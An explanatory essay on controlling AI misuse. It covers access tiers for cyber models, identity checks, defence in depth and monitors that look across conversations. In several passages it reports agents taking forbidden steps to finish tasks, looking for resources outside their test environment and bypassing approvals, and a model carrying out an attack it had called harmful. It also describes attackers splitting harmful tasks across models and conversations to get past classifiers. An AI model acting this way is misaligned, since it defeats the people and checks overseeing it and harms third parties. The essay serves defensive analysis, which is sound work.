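Anthropic's tiers differ in what the model is willing to do and how heavily it is filtered, but every user of Fable or Mythos reaches the same underlying model. OpenAI's mainline tiers work the same way. OpenAI's cyber models are trained further, so their weights differ from the public model's, but the August tests suggest that the public model already had most of the ability.

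An attacker can therefore get the restricted help by getting past either the identity check or the safeguards on an ordinary account. Careful vetting of Mythos users does not strengthen the classifiers on Fable. The US government seems to have treated both routes as one risk in June, when its response to a reported bypass of Fable's classifiers took both models offline.

If access tiers limited what the model can do, rather than what it will agree to do, a jailbreak on a public account would expose much less. The simplest way is to give only approved users the stronger model, as Anthropic did in April, but everyone else then also loses its help with programming, medicine and ordinary office work. Switchable modules such as GRAM's would let a provider withhold individual subjects, though researchers have tested them only on fairly small models.

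Evžen Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes matching users to subjects. Classifiers sort each answer into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and the system compares these with the user's verified credentials, such as a post at a research institute. In symbols, user $u$ may see answer $y$ only if

$$C(y) \subseteq K(u)$$

where $C(y)$ is the set of risk categories that apply to the answer and $K(u)$ is the set that the user's credentials cover. Suppose a scientist at the diagnostics company has credentials for virology only. An explanation of how a virus enters cells has $C(y) = \{\text{virology}\}$, so the scientist can read it. An answer that also falls under software exploits stays blocked. A recipe for bread has no risk categories, so anyone can read it.

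This makes the classifier's job easier, because it only has to recognise the subject of an answer, even if disguised, without guessing the user's intentions. Wybitul suggests building the classifiers from small modules inside the main model, trained with gradient routing, so that they aren't less capable than the model they monitor. When the modules detect a restricted subject, the system blocks the answer. A developer might also be able to switch the modules off for users without the right credentials, which would limit what the model is able to do for them as well as which answers they receive.

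Wybitul's proposal is theoretical and leaves open how to verify credentials and define the categories. Anthropic's programmes are a coarse version of the idea, with separate approvals for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Finer categories would give each user less unnecessary access, but someone would have to check many more kinds of credentials.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

An access tier works like an access control list of approved accounts, so, like any identity check, it is vulnerable to stolen logins and verified users with bad intentions.

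Both companies work hard to prevent account theft. OpenAI requires individual users to register a physical security key, and turns off password logins and the usual email recovery. Users who lose all their keys and recovery codes may lose their accounts. Anthropic requires its Red Team customers to use devices that their organisation controls and to limit which outside addresses those devices can reach. These measures stop most attempts to steal a login with a fake web page. They do less against an attacker who has taken over an approved user's computer, because the attacker can use a session the user has already opened.

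Account security doesn't stop an approved employee who decides to misuse the model. Background checks and limits on the number of users reduce this risk, but it grows with the programme. Suppose 200 organisations each have 75 approved users, and each user has a one in 10,000 chance per year of misusing their access or losing control of it. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

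$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{15{,}000} \approx 0.78$$

A provider that wants to reach most of the world's defenders has to expect some misuse, so it needs to detect misuse quickly and withdraw access. Detection depends on logs. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, partly because some attacks become visible only across many requests. But some customers are exempt and can use the programme with no data retention. Anthropic is developing a system that would run automated checks on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure, which could narrow this gap.

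### Permission to test a particular system

A verified identity also doesn't establish that the user may attack a particular system. In OpenAI's example, the user typed the address of a website, and GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the test. Hardy's compiler accepted file names in the same way. OpenAI forbids testing systems without permission and monitors for misuse, but the request included no proof that the owner had agreed. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about "what systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorized".

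A design closer to object capabilities would tie the permission to the target. The owner of a system could issue a signed token that names the system and expires after a week, and the agent's network tool would connect only to systems for which it held a token. This would keep the agent from connecting to systems outside its assignment, but a user could still copy the finished exploit and run it elsewhere, so the provider would still have to vet users.

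An agent that analyses malware or suspicious emails for defenders may also come across instructions that an attacker wrote for it, and its model has been trained to refuse less. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". It advises customers to run them without access to sensitive systems or the open internet, and to have risky actions reviewed before they take effect.

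### Resale and access on behalf of others

OpenAI forbids approved customers from reselling their access, passing other people's requests through it or building it into products for outsiders. Suppose a security firm with Daybreak Red connected the cyber model to a chatbot on its public website. The chatbot would be a confused deputy, giving every visitor the firm's tier without any check, because OpenAI would see requests from an approved account.

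The ban is contractual, and technology can enforce only part of it. An approved user can always relay a stranger's question and send back the answer, much as Alice writes whatever Bob sends in Miller's example. OpenAI accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses, which makes a copied key harder to use elsewhere. But a relay inside the customer's network would still have an approved address.

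Access to AI models is already being resold illicitly. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with resold access to other models. That access may have come mostly from ordinary accounts, but a verified account would be worth more to an attacker, so providers should expect people to try to sell verified accounts too.

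A complete ban on sharing would prevent security firms from helping their clients, so both companies allow some exceptions. OpenAI has a partner programme for firms that want to serve customers. Anthropic distinguishes three arrangements:

- In a managed service, the firm's staff use the model and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed. Firms can apply to offer this.
- In a constrained product, clients use software built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Firms can apply for this at the Defense Access level.
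- In an unconstrained product, clients could, for example, write their own prompts. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for these.

The permitted arrangements are a form of attenuation, since the client gets something much weaker than the firm's access. How much weaker depends on the firm, whose reviewed report might contain only a list of flaws and fixes or might include a working exploit that the client could use against someone else.

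### Who gets access

Access tiers help only the defenders admitted to them, and the AI companies decide whom to admit. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power in the cybersecurity industry, where competitive advantage used to come mostly from talent, data and infrastructure.

Small teams find it harder to qualify. A penetration testing firm (one that clients hire to attack their systems) can apply for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Without either, it needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. A skilled person who works alone may therefore be limited to Defense Access. The application also takes time and staff that a large bank can spare more easily than a rural hospital.

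An applicant's country matters too. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing an organisation, including its legal environment and the risk that someone diverts the model's abilities to other uses or compels the organisation to share its access. These concerns are sensible, but a careful hospital can't change its country's laws. Teams in poorer countries also find it harder to afford certification, security keys and paid plans.

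The two companies sometimes favour different customers. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month under its arrangement with the company. Either policy may be reasonable, but in both cases a private company is making decisions about national security largely on its own terms.

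The companies reply that most defenders don't need the highest tiers. Their public models can review code and help fix known flaws, and Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. OpenAI's *Daybreak* also advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in a widely used operating system, a hospital in a country with no access can install the same update. These shared updates are probably the best answer to the objection, though they don't help with local software that no partner examines or old machines that no longer receive updates.

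Another reply is that the restrictions give defenders time to prepare. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a limited period before advanced offensive abilities become widely available. Anthropic predicted, in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*, that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If so, a head start for defenders is valuable even if access eventually leaks beyond verified users. But the same prediction strengthens the case for admitting more defenders quickly, because organisations left out now will have the least time to prepare.

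Anthropic has a conflict of interest in deciding who gets access. It sells its own security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, and it also decides which other firms, some of them potential competitors, may build products on the model. An applicant that Anthropic refuses can reapply after seven days, but only to Anthropic. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing. If such a body also decided who got access, it would remove the conflict of interest, but it would still have to decide which certificates to accept and which governments to trust.

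## Which harms need which control

The right control depends on the harm. The diagnostics company's assistant could explain to an employee how to make a virus more dangerous, or it could pay a fraudster €40,000. Taking away its payment tool would prevent the payment but not the explanation, which would need a different control, such as removing its knowledge of virology.

### Five questions

The answers to five questions largely determine which controls can prevent a given harm:

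1. Is the harm in the information itself, or in an effect on the world? If the answer is the dangerous part, a person acts on it and limits on tools don't help. If a tool causes the harm, ordinary code can limit the tool.
2. Can a developer separate the skill from ordinary competence? If not, removing it would ruin the product.
3. Can anyone verify the legitimate users? If so, a provider can restrict the ability without denying it to everyone.
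4. Will an adversary hold the weights? If so, most of the developer's controls disappear.
5. How much harm does one failure do? The greater the harm, the less often a control can be allowed to fail.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering training data worked well for facts about biological threats, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents. In two earlier studies that they compare with their own, filtering out toxic text sometimes made safety-trained models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge but not tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any specific knowledge.

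A rough formula helps with the last question. If people make $n$ harmful attempts a year, a share $p$ of them succeed, and each success does harm $H$ on average, the expected harm is

$$E = n\,p\,H$$

Suppose 10,000 people a year ask for a fraudulent letter, 1% get one, and each letter costs a victim €500. The expected harm is €50,000 a year. Now suppose only ten people a year seek help with a pathogen, 1% get it, and one in 1,000 of those causes an outbreak that costs €1 trillion. The expected harm is €100 million a year, with the same 1% failure rate.

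Controls act on different parts of this formula. Closing suspicious accounts lowers $n$, refusal training and classifiers lower $p$, and a cap on payments lowers $H$. Removing an ability also lowers $H$, because a successful jailbreak then gives the attacker less.

### When an adversary has the weights

Classifiers, access tiers, usage logs and module switches run on the developer's servers, so anyone who downloads a model can run it without them. Refusal training stays in the downloaded weights, but fine-tuning can undo much of it. The only lasting protection is for the model to lack the dangerous knowledge, either because it never learned it or because the developer deleted the module that held it.

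Even that protection is limited, since relearning takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and test questions cost over $200,000 to make and cover only a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. But nobody yet knows how much effort it would take to build a dataset useful for a real attack.

Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's classifier, Anthropic trained a new one within weeks. A developer can't make such a fix to copies on other people's computers, so it has to judge an open model by what a well-equipped attacker might do with it years later. Theft of the weights has the same effect.

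But having a model's weights gives an attacker no authority over someone else's system. A fraudster could download the model that the diagnostics company uses and practise on it for months, and the accounting system would still block a payment to an unapproved account.

Restricting a closed model also becomes less useful as other developers release better open models, because it mainly denies attackers the capabilities that the best open model lacks. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models were only six to twelve months behind closed ones.

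### Help towards a biological weapon

For biological weapons, the harm is in the information, and a single failure could be catastrophic, which justifies burdensome controls. But the dangerous knowledge can only partly be separated from beneficial knowledge. Anthropic notes that scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. A filter that removed everything useful for weapons would also remove a good deal of medicine.

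Verification is more promising, because most people who need advanced virology work for institutions that can vouch for them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining it with data filtering. A provider would train the model without the dangerous material and let it consult a database of that material only when working for a trusted user. Filtered models can still use dangerous information supplied to them as text, which is normally a weakness but would be useful here. Access to the database would resemble an object capability, since an administrator could grant it to one scientist's assistant and withdraw it later. A jailbreak on any other account would reach a model that lacked the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and looking facts up may not fully replace learning them in training.

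Until something like this exists, the best available controls are a weaker model for most users' biology questions, classifiers with a wide safety margin, and verified access for scientists. A developer should not publish the weights of a model that gives substantial uplift in this field. These controls work best against novices and small groups, because a state weapons programme has its own scientists and may be able to take over a verified account.

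### Writing software exploits

An exploit is information too, but writing one takes much the same skill as ordinary programming, and defenders write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public model, Fable 5.1, may now look for vulnerabilities, but the system still sends a weaker model requests to write exploits, run test attacks or search compiled programs for flaws. Vetted users can apply for Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions. Partly because of this change, programmers see about 60% fewer interventions per session.

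This line is sensible because a program's owner can start to fix a flaw as soon as someone finds it, while an attacker still has to write the exploit. Owners also usually have the source code, so the restriction on compiled programs mostly affects outsiders. But an attacker could find a flaw with Fable 5.1 and use another model to exploit it. Every model that Anthropic tested after Amazon's report could write the one exploit in question, though harder flaws would take more skill to exploit.

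One safeguard failure usually does limited harm, because an exploit stops working on systems whose owners have installed the fix. The exceptions are flaws in very widely used software and in systems such as power grids. It is therefore worth having access tiers, classifiers, and proof that the user has permission to test a particular system. Fast repairs matter at least as much, and only they still work once an open model has the same ability.

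### An agent tricked into paying or leaking

No developer would remove a model's ability to pay an invoice or send an email. Verifying the user doesn't help, because the employee is genuine and the hostile text comes from someone else. But the company can limit the assistant's authority, and ordinary code does this well. The cap in the refund example limits a day's losses to $2,000 whatever the model does.

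Leaks are harder to contain than bad payments. A company can limit how much money it can lose in a day, but it can't take back a patient's test result once it has leaked, and one email can carry thousands of them. It should keep such data away from agents that don't need it, or seal it as TACIT does, and restrict where agents can send the rest. Training a model to ignore injected instructions is still useful, because fewer bad calls reach the checks and staff have fewer requests to approve.

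### Manipulation in ordinary conversation

Persuasion draws on the same skills as teaching, selling and comforting. A conversation may involve no tool calls that code could check, and verifying a user's identity is little help in predicting whether they will use an argument honestly. The verified user can also be the victim, if the model misleads them.

There is little experimental evidence about this harm. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had models write tweets meant to lower a particular person's opinion of a politician. A strong and a weak model together did better than either alone, by about 5 percentage points when the tweets targeted one person and 33 when they had to sway two people at once. GPT-4 simulated the targets, so real people might react quite differently.

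Developers mostly have to rely on the model's own judgement. One bad conversation usually does little harm, but a popular model repeats the same tendency with millions of people, so testing before release is especially valuable. Monitoring could also help. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, suggest tracking a user's state across conversations, because a delusional belief may grow over weeks without any single conversation looking alarming. This would mean keeping months of records on vulnerable people, many of whom would reasonably object. When an agent posts its own messages, a platform can at least limit how many it sends and from how many accounts.

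### An agent that breaks rules to finish its task

An agent can also cause harm without being attacked, by taking a forbidden step to complete a legitimate task. The harm depends on what the agent can reach, so limiting its authority is again the main control. The limits have to be broader than those against prompt injection. An injected instruction usually calls for one action and fails if the agent lacks the tool for it, whereas an agent trying to finish a task may try every other route, as OpenAI's agents did.

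Training probably also makes a large difference, since attempted attacks in the simulated scenarios fell from 60% of runs with Mythos 5 to 0.3% with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 significantly less likely to look for resources outside its test environment when a task was otherwise impossible. Mythos 5.1 can still sometimes bypass approvals, and Anthropic acknowledges that its tests cover fewer impossible tasks than it would like.

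In both the UK AI Security Institute's test and OpenAI's, setup mistakes made some tasks impossible or nearly impossible. Companies should therefore give agents a way to report that they can't finish a task, and treat that report as an acceptable result.

### The cases compared

| Harm | Information or effect? | Separable skill? | Verifiable users? | Do public weights matter? | One failure | Main controls |
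|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon | Information | Partly | Mostly | Decisively | Possibly catastrophic | Filtered or weaker model for most users, classifiers, verified access |
| Software exploits | Information, then an effect | Hardly | Partly | Yes | Usually limited, sometimes severe | Access tiers, classifiers, proof of permission, fast repairs |
| Tricked agent | Effect | No | Yes, but it doesn't help | Hardly | Capped for payments, not for leaks | Tool restrictions, tracking of data, human approval |
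| Manipulation | Information | No | Rarely helps | Yes | Usually small, but repeated | Model's judgement, monitoring over time |
| Rule-breaking agent | Effect | No | Yes, but it doesn't help | Hardly | Depends on what the agent can reach | Isolation, training, logs outside the agent's reach |

Every control fails against at least one of these harms, even when it works as its designers intended:

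- Refusal training doesn't survive the release of weights. Fine-tuning on harmless samples cut one model's safety score from 94.4% to 33.7%.
- Classifiers can miss harm that an attacker spreads over many conversations.
- Data filtering can't remove the skill of paying an invoice, and reversing it in a model with 6.9 billion parameters took only about $50 of computation.
- Unlearning doesn't stop a misdirected payment either, and ten harmless samples brought back most of what RMU had hidden.
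- Switchable modules protect only a model whose code the operator controls.
- Tool restrictions don't stop dangerous advice, because the model needs no tool to answer a question.
- Access tiers do nothing when a verified user's agent obeys a stranger's email.

### Harm assembled from permitted parts

In January 2025 an attacker set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites press reports that the attacker had asked ChatGPT about the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A control that checks one request at a time would probably not block such questions.

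Jones and colleagues showed that two models together can produce harm that neither would produce alone. The task was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus had the skill but refused, while Llama 2 70B complied but lacked the skill, and neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. Opus did only the difficult, harmless part of the work, so nobody had to get past its safeguards. The gain was smaller with some other models. Mistral 7B, for example, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus. These figures come from artificial programming tasks, with GPT-4 judging the results.

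The finding challenges any approach that relies on judging requests correctly, since Claude could judge every request perfectly and still contribute to the harm. Miller's distinction between permission and authority applies because the attacker has no permission to get flawed code from Claude but can still cause that outcome through a second model.

Later work found that splitting a task helps attackers most against the models that refuse most reliably. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues used 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. GPT-5 answered about 1% of them correctly when asked directly, and the best of the ordinary jailbreaks raised this to 19%. A weak model that split the questions into innocent-looking parts for GPT-5 and combined the replies got 51% right, though some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. Splitting helped very little with OpenAI's o3-mini, which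 already answered 78% correctly when asked directly.

Spreading the parts over separate conversations hides the pattern further. Isak and Dressman tried this with nine models and two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary device. They counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of the necessary components. On average, 19% of attempts succeeded with a single request, 26% with several requests in one conversation, and 37% with a fresh conversation for each part. At least two of the models showed no meaningful increase.

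A provider can respond by looking across requests. Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps a checklist of components for each kind of attack. After conversation $j$ it records a list $v_j$ with a 1 for each component the user obtained and a 0 for the others, then combines the lists:

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_m$$

An entry in $V$ is 1 if the same entry is 1 in any conversation's score. For an attack with three components, conversations that score $(1,0,0)$, $(0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ give $V = (1,1,0)$, so the user has two of the three. Harmless or repeated conversations don't change $V$, and neither do the user's stated reasons. Magnet raised few false alarms and caught 75% of attacks, while a detector that judged each conversation separately caught 45%. Magnet detects only attacks that experts have already listed, and it assumes that each attacker uses one account.

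Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. In their test, an open model that could solve none of a set of hard hacking tasks alone solved 37 to 40% of them by directing GPT-5.2 agents that never saw the whole goal. Their monitor groups similar requests from different accounts and examines a group when enough mildly suspicious ones accumulate. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 81 to 87% of attacks, while a monitor that read each conversation alone caught 75%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the grouping monitor caught 66% and the other 55%. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variations of the same prompt on several accounts.

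These are useful gains, but the false alarms would be a problem in practice. In the hundred-to-one test, the monitor blocked 1.5% of harmless conversations, or about 400 out of 27,200. On a real service, where misuse is much rarer, nearly everyone it blocked would be innocent. It would work better for choosing cases for closer review.

Neither detector solves the problem Jones and colleagues raised. If an attacker does the malicious part on a private computer, the provider of the strong model sees only harmless requests, no matter how long it keeps its records. Jones and colleagues recommend testing models in combination and repeating the tests as new models appear. A developer can then at least estimate what its model adds to those already available.

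### When layers multiply

Developers usually respond to the weaknesses of single controls by layering several, an approach they call defence in depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much a layer helps. That depends on whether the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, their rates multiply and all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if the failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together in 10% of cases.

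Most real systems lie somewhere between. Suppose that a share $s$ of attacks defeats every layer, because all the layers have the same weakness, and that each of $k$ layers independently misses a share $q$ of the other attacks. The share that gets through is

$$P = s + (1-s)\,q^k$$

If each layer misses 10% of attacks in total and $s$ is 1%, then $q$ is about 9.1%. Two layers then let through 1.8% of attacks instead of the 1% that multiplying their miss rates would give. Ten layers let through 1%, and only adding a layer without the shared weakness would lower that further.

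*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much the layers that check agents' actions overlap. One layer was a set of 174 fixed patterns, and the others were language models that judged each action. The table shows the share of 560 dangerous actions that pairs of layers missed.

| Pair | Each alone | Both, if independent | Both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
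| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

where $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the share that both layers missed and $g$ is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the rules and the model, $n$ is about 2.1. For the two models it is about 1.3, so the second model added roughly a third of a layer.

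A layer's accuracy on its own doesn't show how much it adds to the others. Yang added a set of rules for cloud computing, which reduced the rules' misses by a fifth but caught nothing that the combinations of three models had missed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that the overlap between models may grow, citing evidence that more capable models make more similar mistakes and that a model acting as judge favours models that resemble it.

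However, nobody was trying to defeat Yang's checks, and an attacker would look for actions that both layers miss. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in a field they weren't written for. They were mostly a list of forbidden patterns, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder advise permitting only what a rule allows. The limited payer follows that advice, so it automatically rejects unfamiliar account numbers.

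Layers can share a weakness that has nothing to do with models. OpenAI's agents ran in tens of thousands of separate sandboxes, but every sandbox used the same package service.

### Remove the ability, rely on judgement or distrust the model

Researchers disagree about where to put most of the effort. Some would remove dangerous abilities wherever they can. Their best argument is that a jailbreak can't extract what a model never learned, and that this protection partly survives the release of the model's weights. Roland and colleagues add that separable modules could let legitimate users keep those abilities.

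Critics reply that defenders need the same abilities. Removing an ability also achieves little if a rival's open model has it, and removal doesn't apply to harms that need only ordinary skills.

People who favour relying on the model's judgement start from this overlap, because a model can consider the context of a request and a fixed rule can't. They also argue that a model has to understand harm to avoid it, which is how the earlier studies of toxic text explained their results. O'Brien and colleagues accept the second argument for tendencies but not for precise knowledge.

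Relying on a model's judgement is open to two strong objections. First, an attacker can influence that judgement or, as Jones and colleagues showed, send only requests that the model has no reason to refuse. Second, a model that shows good judgement in conversation may not act on it. Mythos 5, for example, said when asked that an attack would harm a real person, then carried out the attack.

Many security researchers would treat the model as untrusted. Yang, for example, assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and asks only what the checks around it would stop. The great advantage of this view is that its guarantees don't depend on understanding the model and still hold when a company replaces the model with a stronger one.

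Critics usually reply that these guarantees cover only what passes through a tool, and that an untrusted model can still mislead the people who approve its actions. Strict checks can also make an agent much less useful, as they did for CaMeL on travel tasks.

Much of this disagreement disappears once the harm is specified. Removing the capability makes most sense for pathogens, treating the model as untrusted for agents that handle money or data, and relying on the model's judgement for conversation. Software exploits remain contested because there is a reasonable case for each approach, and nobody has measured how much ordinary programming ability a large model would lose if a developer removed its ability to write exploits.

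Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a safeguard that fails in different circumstances from the others to a more reliable one that fails when they do. Their theoretical comparison of seven alignment methods tentatively found many shared weaknesses. Data filtering, refusal training and a payment cap fail for different reasons, so when used together they are less likely to all fail at once.

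### A full set of controls for the office assistant

The diagnostics company can now replace its single assistant with three. All of them use models that run on a provider's servers, and each starts with only the references it needs:

```
pay_invoice = make_limited_payer(ledger, approved_accounts, 5000)

mail_assistant     = new Assistant(public_model, inbox, drafts)
accounts_assistant = new Assistant(public_model, invoices, pay_invoice)
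lab_assistant      = new Assistant(life_science_model, lab_library)
```

The company renews the €5,000 budget each morning. Larger payments need an employee, and adding an account to the approved list needs two, one of whom phones the supplier on a number already in the company's records.

When the fraudster's message arrives, the mail assistant may treat it as genuine and file a false invoice, and the accounts assistant may accept that invoice. The payer then blocks the payment because the account isn't on the approved list and the amount is over the budget. Even if both models fail to detect any fraud, the assistants can pay out at most €5,000 that day, all of it to approved accounts.

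A hidden instruction to send patients' results to a stranger also fails, because the mail assistant has no access to the results and can only write drafts, which an employee reads before sending. If an invoice is due at noon and the supplier's account isn't approved, the accounts assistant can report that it couldn't pay. It has no email tool, so it can't press the bank or impersonate the director.

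Only scientists whom the provider has verified can use the lab assistant. If an accounts clerk asks the public model about modifying a virus, the model's refusal training and the provider's classifiers apply, and a weaker model probably answers. The provider also looks for suspicious patterns across conversations. The company keeps its own log of every tool call, and none of the assistants can change it.

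Different people should control the list of accounts, the payment code and the log, so that one stolen administrator's password can't defeat all three. These arrangements are somewhat inconvenient for the company, since new suppliers wait longer for their first payment and employees have to send the assistant's emails themselves.

Some harms remain possible. A dishonest supplier already on the list could send small false invoices, and a verified scientist could misuse the lab assistant. An employee could get the public model to write a convincing fraudulent letter and send it from home. The mail assistant could summarise a bad contract as a good one, and the director might sign it.
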